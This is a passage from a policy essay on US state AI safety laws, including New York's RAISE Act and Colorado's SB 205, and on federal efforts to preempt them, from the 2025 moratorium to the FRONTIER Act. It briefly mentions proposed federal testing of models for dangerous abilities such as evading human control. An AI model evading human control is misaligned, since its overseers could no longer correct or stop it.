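| Frontier model | Over 10^26 operations and $100 million in computing, plus some distilled models | Over 10^26 operations, at any cost |
| Duties of all covered developers | Publish a safety protocol, record tests, install safeguards, report incidents within 72 hours | Publish basic facts about each model, report critical incidents within 72 hours, not mislead anyone about catastrophic risk |
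| Extra duties of large developers | None | Publish and follow a plan for catastrophic risks, summarize risk assessments, register with the state |
| Ban on releasing a model that poses unreasonable risk | Yes | No |
| Maximum penalty | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

A startup could now come under the law more easily, because the minimum training cost is gone and 10^26 operations will get cheaper. But if its revenue is $500 million or less, it mostly has to publish information such as a contact method, the model's release date and its intended uses. The attorney general's penalties apply only to large developers. The law doesn't cover a company that only builds on someone else's model, and it appears not to cover one that fine-tunes such a model unless the company itself uses 10^26 operations.

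The argument about Little Tech mostly fails against RAISE. Perault and Ramaswamy cite a study of Europe's privacy law in which profits fell by 12% at small companies and by less than 5% at large ones. That is a good reason to place lighter demands on small companies, as New York does. Their point about RAISE's reach still holds, because the amended law kept the same clause on models operating in New York.

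The sponsors respond to the objection about cost in the findings at the start of the 2026 bill, which State Senator Andrew Gounardes introduced. They write that major developers already publish safety frameworks voluntarily, but that not all developers give the public consistent and sufficient information. If so, the law adds little cost for companies that already do this well. It also adds little benefit in their case, as long as they keep publishing voluntarily.

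Frazier quotes a sponsor who said the bill would protect "everyone in the city, state, country, and world", and takes this as a tacit admission that New York is legislating for people outside the state. The admission is weak because a law that makes the world safer also makes New Yorkers safer.

The charge that state AI laws regulate beyond state borders fits California's AB 1018 and Colorado's SB 205 better, because neither had a clause confining it to the state. AB 1018, still a proposal when the essay appeared, would have required developers to evaluate their systems for discriminatory effects and submit to outside audits. Perault and Ramaswamy note that it might cost local agencies hundreds of millions of dollars a year, but that burden would fall on California agencies, not on interstate commerce. SB 205, already enacted, imposed similar duties to prevent discrimination by algorithms.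 Allon Kedem pointed out on a16z's panel that courts may read a law without geographic limits as applying only within the state, to avoid striking it down.

### Whether better data would help judges

In *The Evidence Gap*, Ramaswamy and Perault discuss a problem with *Pike* itself: judges rarely have figures for costs or benefits. They ask how far costs must exceed benefits to be "clearly excessive," and whether $3 or $4 of cost for each $1 of benefit would be enough if $2 is not.

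Ramaswamy and Perault want governments and companies to produce the missing evidence. Legislatures would attach to every AI law an estimate of its costs, evidence of the harm it addresses and the alternatives they rejected. Reviews every six to twelve months would then compare the estimates with results. The federal office that reviews regulations would also analyze state laws, and attorneys general from other states could tell the court what a law costs their residents. Companies could report compliance costs anonymously to the Commerce Department, though firms that want a law struck down have a reason to overstate them. Ramaswamy and Perault accept that better records might help some laws survive and cause others to fail.

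Even a perfect estimate of farmers' costs would not resolve Barrett's objection in *Ross* that California's interest in keeping out inhumane products "cannot be weighed on a scale opposite dollars and cents". Ramaswamy and Perault answer critics of cost-benefit analysis by pointing out that federal agencies have done it since the Reagan administration. But agencies do it as part of making policy, and Barrett objected that judges who did the same would be making policy too.

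Her objection applies to some AI laws more than others. Colorado's discrimination rules express a moral judgment about fairness, much as the pork law expressed one about cruelty. RAISE is meant to prevent deaths and property damage, which regulators often value in dollars. Barrett also wrote that she would have let the producers' claim proceed if a court could have balanced the two sides. Based on the 2023 votes, she and the four dissenters would form a majority for at least hearing a claim against a safety law that imposed a comparable burden.

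Even then, the figures may not exist. A law that cut the yearly chance of a $1 billion accident by one in a thousand would be worth about $1 million a year, but only about $1,000 if it cut the chance by one in a million. There is no long record of AI catastrophes from which a judge could estimate which is closer. RAISE might supply some of the missing evidence, since from 2028 a new state office must report each year on the safety incidents it has reviewed.

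### Colorado's law in court

In April 2026 the AI company xAI sued in federal court over Colorado's SB 205, partly on dormant Commerce Clause grounds. The Justice Department also challenged the law. It had a new task force, set up under a December 2025 executive order, for challenging state AI laws. Colorado rewrote SB 205 in May, before any court had ruled.

That removed the text xAI had attacked, so a judge asked to apply *Pike* to Colorado's rules would have to weigh a different law. The lawsuit may have hurried the rewrite, but by September 2025 the governor who signed SB 205 was already campaigning for major changes, and the legislature had delayed the law's start.

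## The case for a federal law that overrides the states

Congress could override the AI laws of all 50 states with a single statute, whereas a lawsuit like xAI's can remove only one state law at a time. On a16z's podcast with Frazier and Perault in late 2025, Ramaswamy based his argument for national rules on the country's founding, the way companies train models, and competition with China.

### What the founders feared

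Ramaswamy said that giving Congress control of interstate commerce was "as much an international issue as it was a domestic issue", because the new country had to face foreign powers as a single nation. Frazier added that delegates from a few states had met at Annapolis before the Constitutional Convention and concluded that the country would not survive with a fragmented economy.

This history is a weak reason to override today's state AI laws, because few of them obstruct trade as the states did in the 1780s. Frazier also described a debate that can support either side. James Madison proposed letting Congress veto any state law that went against the national interest. Thomas Jefferson objected that only about one state bill in a hundred would affect that interest. The framers rejected the veto, and Frazier concludes that they left such laws to the courts. But they also let Congress override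 state laws by passing its own, which is harder than vetoing them.

Frazier's better argument is about who can vote on the rules. Of the three men on the podcast, only Ramaswamy could vote in California, yet all three would use models shaped by California's rules, and all three help to elect Congress. This is a good argument for a federal law that contains rules, but a law that only blocked state rules would take away what Californians had voted for without giving anyone else anything.

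### Fifty ways to train a model

Ramaswamy's main worry is still that no company could train a separate model for each state. Frazier recalled that when Ted Lieu, a Democratic congressman from California, asked a witness whether a lab could comply with even two different sets of state training requirements, the witness shrugged.

They are probably right about training, but none of the three state laws on frontier models specifies how a developer must train one. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Charlie Bullock of LawAI (2026) compares the laws of California, New York and Illinois with a federal proposal. He explains that their transparency provisions are substantially identical, so one company-wide policy could satisfy most of them. The requirements are also loose enough that Elon Musk's xAI complies with California's law by publishing a bare-bones plan. Illinois will also require outside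 audits, which cost money, but a company can be audited without training a second model.

Other state laws come closer to what Ramaswamy describes. Texas prohibits developing an AI system with the intention of producing child sexual abuse material. This law regulates development, but developers can obey it without making a separate model for Texas. Some states have passed child safety laws for chatbots, such as Idaho's Conversational AI Safety Act. These formally regulate the companies that operate chatbots, but Bullock thinks the only realistic way to comply with some of them may be to change how the model is trained or fine-tuned. In that case, one state's law could change the model that everybody uses.

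Even then, a developer could train to the strictest state's standard unless two states made incompatible demands. Suppose Texas required chatbots to refuse questions about abortion pills and California required them to answer. A company that runs its own chatbot could filter answers by the user's location, but that would not be enough if each state required its rule to be built into the model's training. The developer of an open model could not control the filters that other people used.

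So the argument about 50 standards is a good reason for Congress to preempt state rules on training before two states write conflicting ones, but not to preempt disclosure laws. Startups do have trouble keeping up with state legislation. In a16z's *Catching Up on the Current Moment in AI Policy*, a 2026 conversation between Perault and his colleague Collin McCune, Perault said that the firm had warned one of its companies about a state bill that the company had not been following and that would essentially have put it out of business. But a federal law limited to model development would not solve this problem, because a16z wants states to keep their rules on uses of AI, and startups would still have to track those in every state.

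### China

Ramaswamy calls AI a new "control layer" of computing, meaning that people will operate computers by talking to them in ordinary language. He expects the countries whose companies supply that layer to gain an outsized advantage, and he fears software built on the values of an authoritarian government. He pointed out that developers already build heavily on Qwen, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba. He said American companies would find it very hard to compete if they had to comply with 50 state laws on model development. McCune went further and said that without a federal standard "we will lose this AI race to China".

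Neither of them estimated how much state laws would slow American companies. California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026, and in April Anthropic, a California company, announced Mythos, a model whose hacking abilities Bullock calls unprecedented. One state's disclosure law evidently did not keep a leading lab from reaching the frontier of AI. This is weak evidence against Ramaswamy's claim, since he was talking about 50 laws and worries most about startups. His argument would be more persuasive against rules that made open release of models impractical, like the shutdown requirement he read into SB 1047, because developers could turn to Chinese models instead.

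### The moratorium

The published summary of the a16z recommendations that Ramaswamy co-signed in March 2025 did not mention preemption. Ramaswamy and his colleagues wrote only that the federal government, "not individual states", must lead. They also asked the administration to clarify that copyright law protects the training of models, and to create a national institute that would give startups and researchers computing power and data.

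The White House published its AI Action Plan that July. The plan supported open models, as a16z had hoped, but did not propose to preempt state laws. It told agencies to consider a state's AI rules when awarding discretionary funds and said the federal government should not interfere with "prudent" state laws.

By then Congress had tried something much stronger. In May 2025 the House passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI-specific laws for ten years. Senators tied the moratorium to federal broadband money, and a late compromise would have shortened it to five years. On July 1 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium from the bill.

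Perault told Frazier that "we supported the moratorium". In the same conversation, Ramaswamy blamed the hostility to it partly on the name, which sounded like something new, and partly on "a misunderstanding" of the bill, which would have stopped only certain kinds of state regulation. He is right that it did not ban everything, since it exempted generally applicable laws. A state could still have prosecuted fraud committed with AI, for example. Frazier said some members of Congress wrongly believed the bill would have ended ordinary negligence suits.

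But the moratorium's critics had broadly understood its main effect. The Center for American Progress (2025), a liberal think tank, wrote that it would have blocked most AI laws in any state it applied to. The center instead wanted floor preemption, in which federal law would ban the most dangerous uses of AI and states could go further.

The moratorium, which a16z supported, also went further than the firm's own principles. It would have blocked some of the laws a16z tells states to write. Perault acknowledged in the 2026 conversation that the firm's view was "not exactly in line with the moratorium", because a16z would let states pass laws aimed specifically at AI-related harms. McCune still thought the moratorium had been the right thing to do, but only as a temporary reprieve.

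### The executive order

Republican lawmakers tried again in November 2025 to preempt state enforcement of AI laws (Quinlan, 2025). That attempt failed too, and in December President Trump signed Executive Order 14365. According to Fortune (2026), the order directed the attorney general to set up the task force that later challenged Colorado's law, told the Commerce Department to list problematic state regulations, and threatened to withhold broadband and other grants from states with AI laws. The White House said it would not target state laws that prevent fraud or protect consumers and children.

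An executive order cannot preempt a state law by itself. The task force has to persuade a judge that the state law already violates the Constitution or an existing federal statute. One ground named in the order is that a state law unconstitutionally regulates interstate commerce, so the administration relies on the same uncertain doctrine as Perault and Ramaswamy. The threat to grants could work without a court victory, since a state might yield to keep the money. But if a state sued, the administration would have to show that Congress had allowed agencies to attach such conditions.

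### a16z's own proposal

In December 2025 a16z also published *A Roadmap for Federal AI Legislation*, a nine-part plan for Congress that lists no individual author. The plan keeps the firm's division between development and use. States would be responsible for areas including consumer protection, civil rights, children's safety and mental health, and their courts could still hear injury claims. States might also take the lead in fields they have traditionally run, such as insurance and education.

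The roadmap answers the complaint that a16z wants to replace state laws with nothing. It would require parental consent for children under 13 to use AI services, and it would make providers write protocols for users who express suicidal thoughts. It suggests that a federal office test models for dangerous abilities, such as helping with biological attacks or evading human control. Developers of the more powerful models would publish a "nutrition label" listing the model's developer, release date, training data period, intended uses, supported languages and license.

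That label is close to what New York's amended RAISE Act requires of smaller frontier developers. For the largest developers, it is much weaker than the state laws because it includes neither a safety plan nor incident reports. A federal testing office could learn some of the same things, but the roadmap includes no requirement that developers submit their models.

a16z also argues that AI adds no new risk in cybersecurity because it helps defenders as well as attackers. This does not follow, because a hospital with old software may get the new defenses long after the attackers get the new tools.

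In a framework released in March 2026, the White House also urged Congress to preempt burdensome state AI laws. Bloomberg Government's *Trump AI Framework Irks State Lawmakers Fearing Weaker Rules* (2026) reported praise from venture capitalists and criticism from lawmakers in states that already had AI laws. Perault preferred the framework to the moratorium because it focused on development and included a promise to respect the states' police powers.

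### The June draft

In June two members of the House, the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan, released a draft called the Great American AI Act. It offered the states' defenders much more in exchange for preemption than the moratorium had. Large frontier developers would have to publish and follow safety plans, report incidents and submit to outside audits, according to *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026) from the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan. In return, states would lose the power to regulate model development for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

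Bullock argues that the federal government is more capable of enforcing AI rules than the states, which is a better reason for federal rules than any of Ramaswamy's three. Under the Illinois law, AI companies will choose and pay their own auditors, and the state has no explicit power to write detailed rules for the audits. Bullock expects auditors to compete for customers by being easy on them. The draft would have let a federal agency license auditors, police their conflicts of interest and revoke their licenses.

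He nevertheless concluded that the draft would do more harm than good because it preempted too much. It covered any state law "specifically regulating" the development of an AI model, and courts would probably look at what a law does in practice rather than how the state labels it. He cites an earlier Supreme Court case, *National Meat Association v. Harris*, in which the Court held that a federal statute preempted California's ban on certain meat sales because the ban in effect regulated how slaughterhouses operated. In *Ross*, where the producers could rely only on the dormant Commerce Clause, California's pork law survived. The contrast shows why a federal statute would help a16z much more than its constitutional argument.

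Bullock thought the draft would almost certainly override the Texas law on child sexual abuse material and the law that replaced Colorado's SB 205. He thought it might also override many of the chatbot laws that protect children. He worried even more about laws that states had not yet written, since three years is a long time in AI.

On June 16, more than 200 state legislators also objected, asking Congress to remove the preemption, according to Axios' *Trahan faces progressive pushback over federal AI regulation plan* (2026). The group was bipartisan, with 104 Democrats and 98 Republicans.

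### The FRONTIER Act

Obernolte and Trahan introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), on July 23 with four cosponsors from both parties. Its preemption clause covers three subjects related to catastrophic risk: what developers must disclose, who must audit them, and which incidents they must report. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Congresswoman Lori Trahan's office names the California, New York and Illinois laws as the clause's targets. The bill is close to the one-for-one exchange Bullock had recommended.

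| Proposal | State laws displaced | Federal rules in exchange | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 moratorium | Most AI-specific laws | Almost none | Ten years, later five |
| a16z's roadmap | Laws on model development | Basic facts about models, child protections, federal testing | No end date given |
| June 2026 draft | Laws "specifically regulating" model development | Safety plans, incident reports, audits | Three years |
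| FRONTIER Act | Laws on disclosure, audits and incident reports for catastrophic risk | The same duties, plus emergency orders | No end date given |

The preemption clause in the text published by the U.S. House of Representatives (2026) appears not to cover a state law that dictated how to train a model, because such a law would not be about disclosure, audits or incident reports. The bill would remove paperwork requirements that one company-wide policy can mostly satisfy, but might leave in place the kind of law Ramaswamy fears most. A developer could still argue that such a law conflicted with the federal one, but would have to win that argument in court.

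The clause is also unclear about existing laws. It stops states from adopting or enforcing laws that impose "new substantive obligations" on developers. SB 53 is already in force, so California could argue that the law's obligations are not new. The sponsors plainly intend otherwise, but a judge would start with the text. The bill is clearer about child safety, because it expressly lets states protect minors from harms arising from the use of AI systems.

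The federal government would regulate the most powerful models, as Ramaswamy wants, but not in the way he wants. The Commerce Department could suspend development of a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Companies with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would have to hire a federally licensed organization to judge whether their precautions were adequate. Violations of the main duties could cost $1 million a day.

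Perault and McCune had criticized similar ideas earlier in 2026. Perault said that a16z sees even voluntary certification by outside verifiers as a form of licensing, because startups that could not afford it would be at a disadvantage. His objection is weaker against the FRONTIER Act, which requires verification only of companies far too large to be Little Tech. A startup that trained a frontier model would still have to publish a report on it and disclose serious incidents. Representative Scott Franklin, a Republican cosponsor, defended the bill by saying it focuses on a handful of companies and not on startups (Office of Congressman Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026).

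The bill also limits how officials can restrict a model in an emergency, which AI companies might value. On June 12 the administration had used export controls to bar foreign nationals from Anthropic's Fable 5, which in practice forced the company to withdraw the model from the public. Under the FRONTIER Act, officials who wanted to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk would have to follow the bill's procedure, with written findings, time limits and a right to a hearing.

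LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) showed no action on the bill by September beyond its referral to two House committees. The bill will lapse in early January 2027 unless this Congress passes it.

### Money and the midterms

The fight over preemption also moved into elections. a16z was one of the first backers of Leading the Future, a super PAC (a political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums). OpenAI president Greg Brockman also helps fund it. Stan (2026), in *AI lobbying is not about the rules. It is about the venue*, describes the committee as trying to preempt state AI laws. Pluribus News reported that the committee chose Alex Bores, the New York assemblyman who led the RAISE Act to passage, as its first target when he ran for Congress. These were the firm's political choices and are not evidence of what Ramaswamy thinks about Bores.

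The two sides took different lessons from the November 2026 midterms. Trahan (2026) argued in *Voters want rules for AI. Democrats are ready to write them* that voters had backed guardrails on AI and that her party could not wait until 2028 to deliver them. Londono (2026), of the libertarian Cato Institute, agreed in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* that members of the new Congress wanted heavier regulation. But he noted that any bill must survive a presidential veto, which he saw as an opening for a light-touch law.

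If both are right, a16z may struggle to get preemption on the terms in its roadmap. Democrats have little reason to give up state safety laws in exchange for a label on each model, and the president has little reason to sign strict federal rules that leave the state laws in place. A bill that satisfied both Democrats and the president would probably look more like the FRONTIER Act, preempting some state laws and placing heavier duties on the largest developers than a16z has proposed.
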